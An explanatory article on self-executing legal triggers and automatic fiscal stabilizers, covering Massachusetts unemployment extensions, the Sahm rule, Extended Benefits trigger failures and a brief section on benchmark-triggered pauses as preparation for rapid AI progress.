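# Laws that act automatically: statutory triggers, fiscal stabilizers and preparation for rapid AI progress

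## What is a self-executing trigger in law?

A self-executing trigger is a legal rule that puts a stated measure into effect when a stated condition is met, with no further vote and no discretionary decision by an official. In April 2025, for example, new federal data put the twelve-month average unemployment rate in the Springfield area of Massachusetts at 5.2 percent, above the 5.1 percent threshold in state law. The state's maximum duration of unemployment benefits then rose from 26 to 30 weeks without a legislative vote, as Kuznitz reported in *Unemployment benefits in Massachusetts extended after state law triggered*.

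Legislatures write such rules partly because they revise their own work slowly. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, argued that the US Congress tends to make a large change and then leave it alone for years, even after the conditions behind it have shifted, and he calls the result policy drift. Congress can leave the adjustment to an agency or a court, but Kamin prefers to write it into the statute in advance wherever a good measure of the change exists. Officials still collect the numbers and send the payments, but their role is ministerial, meaning that they carry out the rule without judging whether it is wise. Legal scholars also use "self-executing" more loosely. *Self-Executing Statutes in the Administrative State* applies it to statutes that create binding law by themselves, in contrast to those that need an agency to act first, such as parts of the Clean Air Act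 of 1970. A trigger is narrower because it has no effect until a measured condition holds.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a state enacts a law that provides up to 13 additional weeks of unemployment benefits when two conditions are met: the state's unemployment rate, averaged over the latest three months, is at least 6 percent, and that average is at least 110 percent of the same average a year earlier. The federal statistical bureau measures the rate, and the state labor commissioner certifies the result. Payments stop once either condition fails, but not before 13 weeks have passed. The state funds the benefits from its general budget.

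The table sets this invented rule beside the real one in Massachusetts, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 30*.

| Part | Invented rule | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator (the measured quantity) | Statewide unemployment rate | Unemployment rate of each metropolitan area |
| Threshold (the value at which the trigger fires) | 6 percent or more | Above 5.1 percent in any one area |
| Averaging window | Three months | Twelve months |
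| Look-back test (a comparison with an earlier period) | At least 110 percent of the rate a year earlier | None |
| Who measures | Federal statistical bureau | US Department of Labor |
| Who certifies | State labor commissioner | State labor office, which confirmed the change |
| Measure that follows | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits | A maximum of 30 weeks instead of 26 |
| Off-switch | Either condition fails, after at least 13 weeks | Every area is at or below 5.1 percent |
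| Funding | General budget | Trust fund that a tax on employers fills |

The look-back test separates a worsening labor market from one that is always weak. If a state's three-month average unemployment rate is 6.2 percent now and was 5.0 percent a year ago, the ratio is 124 percent and benefits lengthen. If the average is still 6.2 percent a year later, the ratio drops to 100 percent and the extra weeks end, even though unemployment is just as high. Without the test, a state with permanently high unemployment would pay the longer benefits indefinitely.

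Extended Benefits, the permanent US program that adds weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, has most of these parts. The Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* (2020) for Michigan gives a 13-week insured unemployment rate (the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming it) of 5.10 percent for the week ending April 11. That exceeded 120 percent of the corresponding rate in the prior two years, so an extension of at least 13 weeks began on April 26. When Indiana's rate fell to 4.85 percent that autumn, below its 5.00 percent threshold, the Department of Labor announced that the program would end there and stay off for at least 13 weeks. Minimum periods keep a program from repeatedly starting and stopping when the indicator is near the threshold.

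Whether a trigger takes effect can depend as much on funding as on the indicator. The District of Columbia had made one of its triggers conditional on full federal funding, and that condition turned the trigger off in 2021, according to the Department of Labor. Massachusetts pays its benefits from a fund that state officials expect to run out by 2028, and Edelman (2025), in *State extends unemployment benefits to 30 weeks*, noted that the longer benefits would strain it further.

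Drafters also choose the default. The Massachusetts statute sets the ordinary maximum at 30 weeks and lowers it to 26 when every metropolitan area is at or below the threshold. In law, the change that the press called an extension was the end of a reduction. The state had applied that reduction to new claims since July 2023, according to its memo *Maximum Allowable Benefit Weeks for New/Initial Unemployment Claims*. The choice of default could matter if the data ever failed to arrive, because without a figure to satisfy the condition for the cut, claimants would presumably keep the longer period.

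### Continuous rules, switches and penalty triggers

Some automatic rules have no threshold. A household that pays a flat 20 percent tax on an income of $50,000 owes $10,000. If its income falls to $40,000, it owes $8,000, with no change to the tax code. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, the economist Milton Friedman (1948) proposed that government fix its tax rates and its conditions for relief and keep them unchanged through booms and slumps, because receipts would fall and relief payments would rise on their own whenever incomes dropped. Economists call such arrangements automatic stabilizers. Indexing works in a similar way, as when US Social Security pensions rise with prices by formula.

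A switch behaves differently near its line. In Massachusetts a tenth of a percentage point in one metropolitan area separates 26 weeks from 30, while a rise from 5.2 to 9 percent adds nothing more. Legislators can soften the jump by building a staircase. Eleven other states periodically reset their maximum weeks as their unemployment rates or claims change, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

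Penalty triggers, which Kamin calls loud alarms, change the law to something deliberately unpleasant in the hope that the parties will strike a bargain to escape it. The best-known example is sequestration, the automatic and largely across-the-board cuts to US federal spending that follow when Congress breaks a budget rule. Unlike an extension of unemployment benefits, which has to fire at the right time, a penalty trigger succeeds by never firing. If the cuts take effect, they save money, but the threat has failed to produce a bargain.

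Canada's pension plan has a trigger that serves both purposes. If the plan's actuary finds it insolvent over a 75-year horizon and politicians cannot agree on a remedy, contributions rise and cost-of-living increases stop until the next three-yearly review. The threat of these changes gives politicians a reason to bargain, and the changes close part of the gap if they fail to agree. The trigger had never taken effect when Kamin wrote.

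He also describes soft alarms, which only require someone to report or propose something. Under a 2003 law, Medicare's trustees must issue a warning when two annual reports in a row project that general revenue will cover 45 percent or more of the program's costs within a few years. The president must then send Congress a proposal. The warning was in force every year from 2007 to 2013, and Congress passed nothing in direct response, which suggests that an alarm without consequences is easy to ignore.

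### Plans, emergency powers and sunset dates

A contingency plan may describe the same measure as a trigger, down to the amounts and the forms, but someone in authority must still decide to use it. The same is true of emergency powers, even though they are already law. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* distinguishes income support programs that economic conditions trigger automatically from those that Congress creates for a limited time and those that depend on a disaster declaration. If a flood puts thousands out of work, no disaster program begins until an official declares a disaster. The official can therefore consider circumstances that no formula anticipated, but can also delay.

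A sunset date, on which a law lapses, is an automatic trigger that depends only on the calendar. Its real function is often to force a review. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would oblige legislators to reconsider the army at least that often. But a date is a poor guide to when help should end if the forecast behind it proves wrong. Kamin gives the example of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the US stimulus law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress designed it before anyone knew how deep the recession would be, and it turned out to be too small. He argues that provisions tied to economic conditions would have let the stimulus grow as the recession deepened.

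### Three delays

Responding to a new problem takes time because someone has to recognize it, the legislature has to decide what to do, and officials have to carry out the decision. Economists call these delays the recognition, legislative and implementation lags, as OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* explains. A trigger mainly removes the legislative lag.

Its effect on recognition depends on the kind of rule. Friedman held that automatic taxes and transfers eliminate the recognition lag, and he was right about continuous rules, since a worker who loses income owes less tax whether or not anybody has noticed a recession. A switch still has to wait for data. US unemployment figures come out within days of the end of each month, but averaging adds to the wait. If unemployment in one Massachusetts city jumped overnight from 4 to 7 percent and stayed there, the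 twelve-month average would be 5.0 percent after four months and 5.25 percent after five, so the trigger would fire on the fifth month's figures. A three-month average would cross the same line on the second month's figures. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because the statute also has a faster indicator. The cut to 26 weeks generally does not apply to a claimant if new claims exceed 100,000 in any week of that person's benefit year.

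Averaging still makes sense, because a rule that relied on single months would often respond to noise. At an unemployment rate of 6 percent, the margin of error for a monthly change in the national rate is about 0.2 percentage points either way.

A law that changes automatically still depends on an agency to carry it out, and the agency may be slow. In September 2026, Wolman reported in *Mass. unemployment agency 'mismanaged' call center performance, 'failed' to quickly pay claimants* that a state auditor had found the agency was already failing to help jobless residents promptly before its performance fell to a record low. The same agency administers the 30-week rule, so a trigger can lengthen a claimant's entitlement overnight while the claimant still waits for the money. Friedman thought good design could cut this processing time almost to nothing. For example, Kamin suggested a tax credit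 that reaches workers at once because employers withhold less from their pay.

A trigger requires legislators to deliberate before a crisis instead of during it. Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to replace the temporary programs it had been passing in each recession, which had brought disputes and delays. Legislators still had to settle how much help to give and at what level of unemployment, but they did so once, for future recessions. Kamin concedes that a trigger is harder to enact than a simple grant of authority to an agency, since lawmakers must agree on both an indicator and a response. They also give up the chance to use information that does not fit the formula. In his example, a carbon tax can adjust automatically to the quantity of emissions, but no formula can incorporate new research on how strongly the climate reacts to them.

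### False and missed triggers

A trigger is false if it fires when the problem the law addresses is absent, and missed if it fails to fire, or to fire in time, when the problem is present. Kamin tested one simple rule on past data. He looked for rises in the US unemployment rate of at least half a percentage point over six months, and found one in each of the eleven recessions since the Second World War, on average three and a half months after the recession began. Outside recessions and their immediate aftermath, such a rise had occurred only twice, so the rule would have produced two false triggers and no misses. However, eleven recessions is a small sample, and a threshold that fits the past may do less well on a new kind of downturn.

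Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the invented state raised its threshold from 6 percent to 7, it would pay for fewer false alarms but miss some of the milder slumps. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Needless benefits end on their own after a few weeks, but a measure that is hard to reverse calls for more caution about triggering it.

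People can disagree about whether a trigger has fired falsely. When Springfield's unemployment rate crossed the threshold in 2025, the rates in the other six metropolitan areas were all below 5 percent, and the seasonally adjusted rate for the whole state was 4.4 percent, against 4.2 percent nationally. The trigger worked as intended for people laid off in Springfield, but it is harder to say what problem it solved in the rest of the state, and a small-business lobby cited the extension as further evidence of a broken system. Alaska has historically switched Extended Benefits on in January or February and off in June or July, according to the Alaska Department of Labor's *State Extended Benefits*. Work is scarce there in winter, but if the program exists to respond to recessions, a trigger that follows the seasons is firing falsely. The opposite error occurred in 2021, when the program shut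 off in many states while large numbers of workers still relied on it, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*.

### Why the idea has come up for AI

Interest in triggers for AI comes from a worry about speed. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further, until capabilities grow far faster than human researchers alone could achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession. They expect very fast change even without the feedback loop, because a hundred years of progress could fit into ten once AI can take over much of the work of human researchers.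 At that slower pace, a bill that took one year to pass would arrive after ten years' worth of change. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, expects there would be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

If they are right, the legislative lag becomes the most harmful one, and triggers remove it. But while governments have decades of monthly unemployment figures on which to base a trigger, they have no equally settled measure of AI progress. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes a threshold of technical benchmarks, with a panel of experts to confirm that AI has crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for one month and call an international convention. Because it relies on the panel's judgment, the proposal is not fully self-executing, and the pause would mainly give governments time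 to deliberate.

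## How do automatic fiscal stabilizers work, and how much do they stabilize?

Automatic stabilizers, the continuous rules that Friedman favored, depend only on what happens to each household, so they need no agreed measure of how the economy is doing.

Suppose a couple earns $80,000 a year and pays a quarter of it in income tax and social insurance contributions, which leaves $60,000. One of them is out of work for part of the year, and their earnings fall by $20,000. They owe $5,000 less in tax and contributions, and they receive $6,000 in unemployment benefits (untaxed, to keep the sums simple). Their disposable income drops to $51,000, a loss of $9,000. The government has absorbed the other $11,000, or 55 percent of the shock:

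Share absorbed = (fall in taxes and contributions + rise in benefits) ÷ fall in market income

To calculate the share for a whole country, economists add up the changes in market income (Y), taxes (T), social contributions (S) and benefits (B) across all households. The share is then (ΔT + ΔS − ΔB) / ΔY, where Δ is the total change.

The share of lost income absorbed depends on how the income is lost. If the couple had lost the same $20,000 through pay cuts while both kept their jobs, they would have received no benefits and the share would have been 25 percent. A flat tax absorbs a share equal to its rate, while a progressive tax absorbs more than the household's average rate because the lost income had been taxed at the household's highest tax rates.

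### What the estimates measure

Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2010), in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, applied this formula to the United States and 19 EU countries. They ran household data through models of each country's tax and benefit rules as they stood before 2008, and simulated two shocks. In the first, every household's gross income fell by 5 percent. In the second, unemployment rose until total household income had fallen by 5 percent, so a few households lost most of their earnings and the rest lost nothing. The table shows the share of each shock that taxes, contributions and benefits absorbed.

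| | Equal cut in all incomes | Job losses |
|---|---|---|
| EU (19 countries) | 38% | 47% |
| United States | 32% | 34% |
| Denmark | 56% | 82% |
| Germany | 48% | 62% |
| Estonia | 25% | 23% |

When everyone takes a pay cut, automatic stabilizers in Europe and the United States differ less than their reputations suggest, and the US income tax absorbs more of the shock than income taxes do on average in the EU. The difference is larger when people lose their jobs. Benefits alone then absorb 19 percent of the shock in Europe and 7 percent in the United States. These estimates assume that everyone claims the benefits they are owed, so actual absorption is presumably lower where eligible people don't claim.

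Cushioning a household's income does not necessarily cushion its spending. If the couple has savings and expects to be back at full earnings soon, they may spend as before whether or not the government helps. Dolls and colleagues therefore counted only households that could not easily borrow or draw on savings. They identified these households in three ways, by low financial wealth, by not owning a home, and by survey answers about money trouble. By these measures, the stabilizers offset between 13 and 30 percent of the job-loss shock to demand in Europe, and between 7 and 20 percent in the United States. The ranges are wide because it is hard to tell exactly which households are short of cash.

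The simulations hold everything else constant, so they don't show whether stabilizers make the whole economy steadier. McKay and Reis (2016), in *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle*, modeled the entire US economy and concluded that the existing stabilizers had barely any effect on its volatility. The textbook mechanism, in which steadier disposable income keeps demand steadier, contributed almost nothing, partly because people who can smooth their own spending, like the couple with savings, don't need the tax code to do it. Programs that redistribute income or insure people against misfortune could matter much more, and McKay and Reis saw the most potential in expanding safety-net programs such as food stamps. An earlier version, *What is the role of the automatic stabilizers* (Reis and McKay, 2012), also found that some features of the US system dampen the business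 cycle while others amplify it, leaving a mild net effect.

In normal times, a central bank can cut interest rates when demand weakens, which leaves less for fiscal rules to do. It can no longer do this when rates reach zero. Boushey, Nunn and Shambaugh (2019) argue in *Recession Ready*, a collection of proposals for stronger stabilizers, that fiscal policy can then meaningfully change the path of the economy.

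The modest effect on the economy is compatible with the larger effect on households, because stabilizers can replace a third of the income lost to layoffs while total output swings about as much as before. That insurance is still valuable to a family that has just lost a salary. McKay and Reis were more favorable to unemployment insurance in their later paper, *Designing effective automatic stabilisers of the business cycle*, which found that it has a substantial stabilizing effect.

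The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides Congress with nonpartisan estimates, measures only how far the stabilizers move the federal deficit. It estimates how revenue varies with the gap between actual and potential output (what the economy could sustainably produce), and how spending on unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food assistance varies with unemployment. According to CBO's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget*, which uses projections from June 2024, the stabilizers added an average of 0.4 percent of potential output a year to deficits between 1974 and 2023. When output is above potential, they reduce deficits. CBO projected that output would be 1 percent above potential in 2024, and estimated that the stabilizers would reduce that year's deficit by $124 billion, or 0.4 percent of potential output. That is about 40 cents for each dollar of excess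 output, which is close to the results of the household simulations, although CBO includes corporate taxes and the simulations do not.

### Rules without an indicator

The couple's employer withholds less tax because it pays them less, and the unemployment office pays benefits because the worker has lost their job. Boushey and colleagues point out that regular unemployment insurance needs no policymaker to switch it on. Nobody has to watch a national indicator or set a threshold, and officials certify only the individual claim.

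This protects the rules from most of the problems of a switch. Late, missing or revised statistics do not delay them. Nobody gains much by manipulating the national unemployment rate, since no payment depends on it. The response grows as people lose income and shrinks as they find work, so it needs no off-switch. False triggers are rare, at least at the household level, because the rules respond to a person's actual loss of income.

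Continuous rules work automatically only until a legislature changes them. When eurozone governments raised taxes and cut benefits during the debt crisis, the share of income shocks that their tax and benefit systems absorbed fell from 48 percent in 2008 to 24 percent in 2011, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues found in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*. In some of the worst-hit countries the share was negative in some years, meaning that tax and benefit changes added to households' losses.

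### The 2019 proposals to add switches

Continuous rules also respond at much the same rate in a mild recession and a severe one. Those in the United States are small by international standards, and state and local governments, which find it hard to borrow, tend to cut spending just as the economy weakens. Congress usually fills the gap with new laws, which take time to pass. *Recession Ready* collected six proposals for providing more support automatically, each with a trigger.

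Two of the six proposals would turn past emergency measures into standing ones. One would send payments to households, and the other would raise the federal share of states' health insurance costs. The health proposal would help a state in any quarter when its unemployment rate was more than one percentage point above a benchmark. The benchmark is the 25th percentile of the state's own rates over the previous 15 years, which roughly approximates its normal rate in good times. Another proposal would increase federal grants for transport projects during downturns and reduce them in booms. The remaining three concern cash assistance for poor families, longer and larger unemployment benefits, and food assistance.

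Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic 'triggers'* describes the food proposal's unusual way of phasing out extra help. High national unemployment would raise the maximum benefit by 15 percent, and the maximum would then stay frozen until food prices caught up with it. This would avoid a sudden cut in families' benefits, but the extra help might last for years after the recession ended.

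### The Sahm rule and its payments

The best-known trigger in the book comes from *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, by Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve. It takes effect when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous twelve months. The rule uses only the change in unemployment because the normal rate drifts over time. CBO's estimates of the normal rate range from 6.2 percent in 1978 to 4.6 percent in 2019, so a fixed threshold of 6 percent would have been below normal in 1978 and far above it in 2019.

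Sahm wanted the trigger to start a payment to every adult, plus half that amount for each dependent child, at a total cost of 0.7 percent of GDP. A second payment would follow a year later only if unemployment had risen by 2 percentage points or more. Once unemployment had peaked, later annual payments would shrink as it fell. If the rate had risen from 5 percent to a peak of 10 and then fallen to 9, the payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds, of the original. Payments would stop when the rate fell to within 2 points of where it started.

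In April 2008 the three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.0 percent, half a point above its low a year earlier. Under Sahm's rule the government would then have sent out about $100 billion, or roughly $500 to a single person and $1,000 to a couple. The actual rebates that year were similar in size and arrived slightly later. The difference was larger in 2009, when the average was 8.5 percent. The rule would have sent out another $100 billion, while the tax credit that Congress passed delivered about $50 billion in small amounts across paychecks.

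The evidence for lump-sum payments comes from the tax rebates of 2001 and 2008. The tax authorities could not send every rebate at once, so they ordered them by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, which let economists compare households that had been paid with similar households still waiting. By one estimate, households spent 50 to 90 percent of the 2008 payments within three months, counting cars and other durable goods. Responses varied widely, and another analysis found that 40 to 50 percent of recipients did not change their spending at all. People tend to spend a payment when it arrives even if they expected it, as Alaskans do with their state's annual oil dividend, so predictable payments would not necessarily be less effective.

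Sahm also offered a weaker version, in which Congress would settle the details in advance and the trigger would only prompt a vote. This would still save weeks of design and programming. In 2008 the tax authorities estimated that they needed 60 days to prepare their systems after the law was final.

Congress adopted neither version, but forecasters adopted the indicator. This evidently frustrated Sahm, who wrote in *The Sahm rule* that "the star was always the stimulus check."

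The Sahm rule has a good record as an indicator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that it had fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. In 1959 and 1969 it also fired before the recession began. In November 1976 it fired without a recession, a case that Sahm's chapter does not count. The rule detects recessions, usually after they have begun, and does not forecast them.

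### The false trigger of July 2024

The indicator rose from 0.30 in March 2024 to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (FRED). Stock prices fell sharply when the July figures came out. Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm said the same day she did not think the country was in a recession. She was right, and the economy grew by an estimated 1.9 percent in 2025, according to CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026). The indicator came close to its threshold again in November 2025, at 0.43. By November 2026 it was back at zero and unemployment was 4.1 percent, according to EconoTimes's *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026).

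A few days before the figures appeared, Fortune (2024) quoted Sahm's warning that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labor market, because of unusual shifts in labor supply after the pandemic and a rise in immigration. Her point is that the rule responds the same way whether unemployment rises because employers want fewer workers or because more people start looking for work. Suppose a town has 1,000 people in the labor force, 40 of them unemployed. If employers lay off six people, unemployment rises from 4.0 to 4.6 percent. If six newcomers arrive and start looking for work instead, it rises to 4.57 percent, although nobody has lost a job. Either increase would set off the trigger if it lasted, but in the second case the rate should fall again as hiring catches up.

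Her explanation is probably incomplete. The Congressional Research Service found that almost two-thirds of the previous year's increase in unemployment came from people who had lost jobs, mostly through temporary layoffs or jobs that had ended. About a third came from people entering or reentering the labor force. But layoffs were still lower than before the pandemic, and total employment was still growing. The labor market had cooled from an unusually tight state, and it then stopped cooling.

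If Sahm's payments had been law, the July 2024 reading would have triggered about $200 billion in payments, given a US economy of about $29 trillion. There would have been no second payment, because unemployment never rose by another 2 points. But a lump sum, unlike an extension of benefits, is paid all at once and can't be stopped partway. This is a strong argument for Sahm's weaker version, or for a second condition. Requiring that employment also be falling would have blocked the 2024 payment. It would sometimes have delayed payments in a real recession, although employment typically starts to fall within the first three months.

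### Arguments against larger stabilizers

The most common objection is cost. Reason, a libertarian magazine, was glad that automatic checks had never become law, since the federal government was $35 trillion in debt and heading for a $2 trillion deficit that year. Sahm, who compares her proposed payments to a rainy-day fund, concedes that they probably would not pay for themselves and might require higher taxes or lower benefits in good years. But the federal government has not been saving in good years, so the first payments would probably add to the debt.

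The better reply is that Congress spends the money anyway. Between 2008 and 2012, it sent households more than $420 billion in broad stimulus through three policies, and it let the last one expire while unemployment was still nearly 8 percent. CBO also finds that deficits tend to rise in recessions even after it removes the effect of the stabilizers, partly because lawmakers pass new measures. The existing stabilizers did not cause the present debt problem either. In CBO's 2024 projections, deficits over the following decade average 6.3 percent of potential output with or without them.

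Automatic payments enacted during an expansion look cheaper in official estimates than payments Congress waits to vote on during a recession. CBO would count the full amount of the recession payments, but only the expected cost of the automatic ones, which is the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Once a recession has begun, automatic payments can look more expensive, because relief that lasts until unemployment falls may have a higher official cost than relief that stops on a fixed date.

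Incentives are a harder problem, because the share of a job loss that the government absorbs is roughly the share of a new salary that it takes back. Denmark's 82 percent means that a typical worker in the simulation who lost a job kept most of the household's income, but someone returning to work would gain only about 18 percent of the new earnings. McKay and Reis, in *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers*, weighed the benefits of unemployment insurance against the weaker incentive to work. They calculated that the stabilizing benefit justifies replacing 13 percentage points more of a worker's lost wages than would otherwise be optimal. Their model is calibrated to the US economy, so the result supports somewhat higher benefits there but doesn't show that Danish levels would be right. Sahm's payments mostly avoid the incentive problem, because a person receives the same amount whether or not they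 work.

Stimulus works by putting idle workers and factories back to work, so when a supply shock limits output through a shortage of oil, parts or healthy workers, extra spending is more likely to raise prices. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, objected in 2024 that the Sahm rule was meant for a fall in the demand for labor, and Sahm agreed in an article that Fortune (2024) reported. The same problem would arise if AI let companies produce more with fewer workers, since unemployment could then rise while output grew.

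Defenders answer that Congress can still step in. Equitable Growth describes triggers as a backstop and notes that lawmakers can extend help past the point where a trigger would end it, or end it sooner. But an override takes time, and Sahm's payments would go out within a few months of the trigger. The objection is weaker against ordinary unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a lost wage whatever the cause of the layoff. It is strongest against payments to everyone, which are mainly meant to raise spending.

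## Why do automatic extensions of unemployment benefits often fail to switch on?

As of July 2026, no state had paid Extended Benefits for any week of unemployment since April 9, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Low unemployment explains much of that. But the program has also started late, or not at all, when many people were running out of regular benefits, and Congress has repeatedly passed temporary programs to fill the gap.

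### The rules

Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate. States may also adopt either or both of two other triggers, one of which has two levels.

| Trigger | Threshold | Look-back test | Weeks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Insured rate of at least 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Optional, insured rate | At least 6% over 13 weeks | None | Up to 13 |
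| Optional, total rate | At least 6.5% over three months | At least 110% of the rate for the same months in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Optional, total rate, higher level | At least 8% over three months | The same 110% test | Up to 20 |

States compile the insured unemployment rate every week from their claim records. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the total unemployment rate each month from a survey. The extensions don't add together, so nobody gets more than 20 extra weeks. The Hawaii Department of Labor explains that the mandatory trigger turns off when either half of its test fails. Payments then stop at once for everyone, even a claimant six weeks into a 13-week extension.

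Claimants receive the same weekly amount as before, but under stricter conditions. They must have worked the equivalent of 20 full-time weeks in the period that determines their eligibility and must keep up a "systematic and sustained" search for work, and they lose the benefit if they refuse a suitable job.

At the recent national average benefit of $475 a week, 13 extra weeks cost $6,175 per claimant. The state pays half from its tax on employers. The federal government pays the other half, along with all of the administrative costs, from a separate employer tax. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the federal half is subject to sequestration, so automatic budget cuts can reduce it.

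### The District of Columbia under both tests

The District of Columbia, which the program treats as a state, had an unusually weak labor market in early 2026. Its total unemployment rate was 6.7 percent in December 2025, up from 5.3 percent a year earlier, according to the D.C. Department of Employment Services' *Employment Status for the Civilian Population*. The department reported that the rate was still 6.7 percent in January and 6.5 percent in February, compared with 5.9 percent in February 2025.

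The three-month average was therefore (6.7 + 6.7 + 6.5) / 3, or about 6.6 percent, which is above the optional threshold of 6.5. For the look-back test, if we assume a rate of 5.9 percent throughout the previous winter, although it was lower in December, the ratio is 6.6 / 5.9, or 112 percent, which is above the required 110. The District passed both parts of the optional test, under which people who had run out of benefits would have received up to 13 more weeks.

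The U.S. Department of Labor (2025) reported an insured unemployment rate of 1.8 percent in mid-November 2025. The rate would have had to almost triple to reach the 5 percent that the mandatory test requires.

The District paid no Extended Benefits, apparently because it never restored the trigger that had turned off with full federal funding in 2021.

### Most unemployed people do not claim

The two rates differ so much mainly because they count different people. In June 2026 the District had 24,400 unemployed residents, according to the D.C. Department of Employment Services. In the third week of that month, only 7,115 people were claiming regular benefits, equal to 29 percent of the number unemployed, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). Commuters also make the District's insured rate lower. A rate of 1.3 percent implies about 550,000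 covered jobs, but the city's labor force is only about 403,000, so the calculation must include many jobs that commuters hold.

National figures are similar. The National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2026), which campaigns for workers' rights, compared 7.57 million unemployed people in February 2026 with 1.85 million on state benefits, a ratio of 24 percent. Unemployment had risen by almost 700,000 since January 2025, but the number of people on benefits was about the same as a year earlier. By June the national insured rate was 1.2 percent, so claims would have to more than quadruple before an average state reached the mandatory threshold.

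In some states, claims fell while unemployment rose. The table combines NELP's comparison of states with the insured unemployment rates the U.S. Department of Labor published in July 2026.

| | Change in unemployment rate, December 2024 to December 2025 | Change in people claiming, January 2025 to January 2026 | Insured rate, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | +0.9 points | −12.8% | 0.3% |
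| Arkansas | +0.6 | −26.4% | 0.5% |
| Arizona | +0.5 | −22.7% | 0.8% |
| West Virginia | +0.5 | −20.3% | 0.9% |
| Oregon | +0.9 | +17.9% | 1.9% |
| Massachusetts | +0.7 | +13.5% | 1.9% |
| Virginia | +0.7 | +27.1% | 0.5% |

Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over 2025, yet its insured rate would have to rise about seventeenfold to reach 5 percent. NELP attributes the low insured rate to state rules. Florida and Arkansas pay benefits for only 12 weeks, while most states pay for up to 26, and some states exclude part-time workers or people who had to quit because of illness or a lack of child care. A short maximum lowers the insured rate because someone out of work for 20 weeks in Florida is still unemployed but no longer a claimant. A state that cuts its regular benefits therefore also makes the federal extension less likely to start.

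State rules probably aren't the whole explanation. People looking for their first job usually have no claim to file, and unemployment can rise because companies hire slowly even if they lay off few people. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reports that weekly new claims fell to that level in late 2026. People who cannot find work eventually exhaust their benefits and drop out of the claims data. This may have happened in the District, where claims rose by about 12 percent in the year to January 2026 but by June were 35 percent lower than a year earlier, while the number of unemployed residents had fallen by only 5 percent.

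Another defect of the mandatory trigger is that the insured rate excludes people already receiving Extended Benefits. Suppose a state has a million covered workers and 60,000 claimants, an insured rate of 6 percent. If 12,000 claimants exhaust their regular benefits and move to the extension, the rate drops to 4.8 percent. The extension could then end, even though none of the 12,000 has found a job.

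The insured rate works as a trigger when layoffs are sudden and very large. In late April 2020 it rose above 5 percent in seven more states, including California, Georgia and Ohio, and the extra weeks became available there in the week of May 10, according to the Department of Labor. Georgia's insured rate was only 0.6 percent in June 2026, but its experience in 2020 shows that a state with a low rate in ordinary times can still respond quickly to a collapse. The trigger is more likely to fail in a slower recession, when fewer people lose their jobs each month but many stay unemployed for a long time.

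### The look-back test ends benefits while unemployment is still high

A state can also lose Extended Benefits without any improvement in its labor market. Suppose its insured rate had been 3 percent for years, then jumps to 5.5 percent and stays there. Under the mandatory trigger's 120 percent test:

- In the first year, the average for the two previous years is 3 percent. The ratio is 183 percent, so the state qualifies.
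- In the second year, the average is (3 + 5.5) / 2, or 4.25 percent. The ratio is 129 percent, and the state still qualifies.
- In the third year, the average is 5.5 percent and the ratio is 100 percent. The extension ends.

A state that had a higher rate of claims before the recession loses the extension sooner. If its normal rate had been 4.2 percent, the ratio would be 131 percent in the first year and 113 percent in the second, so the extension would end a year earlier.

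The optional total-rate trigger is more lenient, because a state has to pass the comparison with only one of the two previous years. It can stay on for two years of constant high unemployment, but in the third year both comparisons fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for more than two years.

The test keeps longer benefits from becoming permanent. But because it measures whether unemployment has recently risen, it can block them in the third year of a slump, even when work is as hard to find as it was the year before.

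### States decline the optional triggers

The total-rate trigger avoids the problem of low claiming, but a state that adopts it must pay half the cost of the extended benefits. It has to pay during a recession, when more people claim regular benefits and employers have fewer workers to pay tax on. At the end of fiscal year 2020, nineteen jurisdictions owed the federal government $34.1 billion for loans to pay regular benefits. If a state does not repay such a loan within about two years, its employers may face higher federal taxes.

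States were more willing to adopt the total-rate trigger when the federal government paid for the benefits. Congress took over the full cost of almost all Extended Benefits from March 2020 to September 2021. The Congressional Research Service found that thirteen states adopted the trigger for that period, under laws that ended it when full federal funding stopped. In those states, benefits could stop even if unemployment was still high. Alaska, by contrast, continued to pay until December 11, 2021, after its total unemployment rate had fallen below 6.5 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Notice of Change in Status of Extended Benefit Program for Alaska* (2021).

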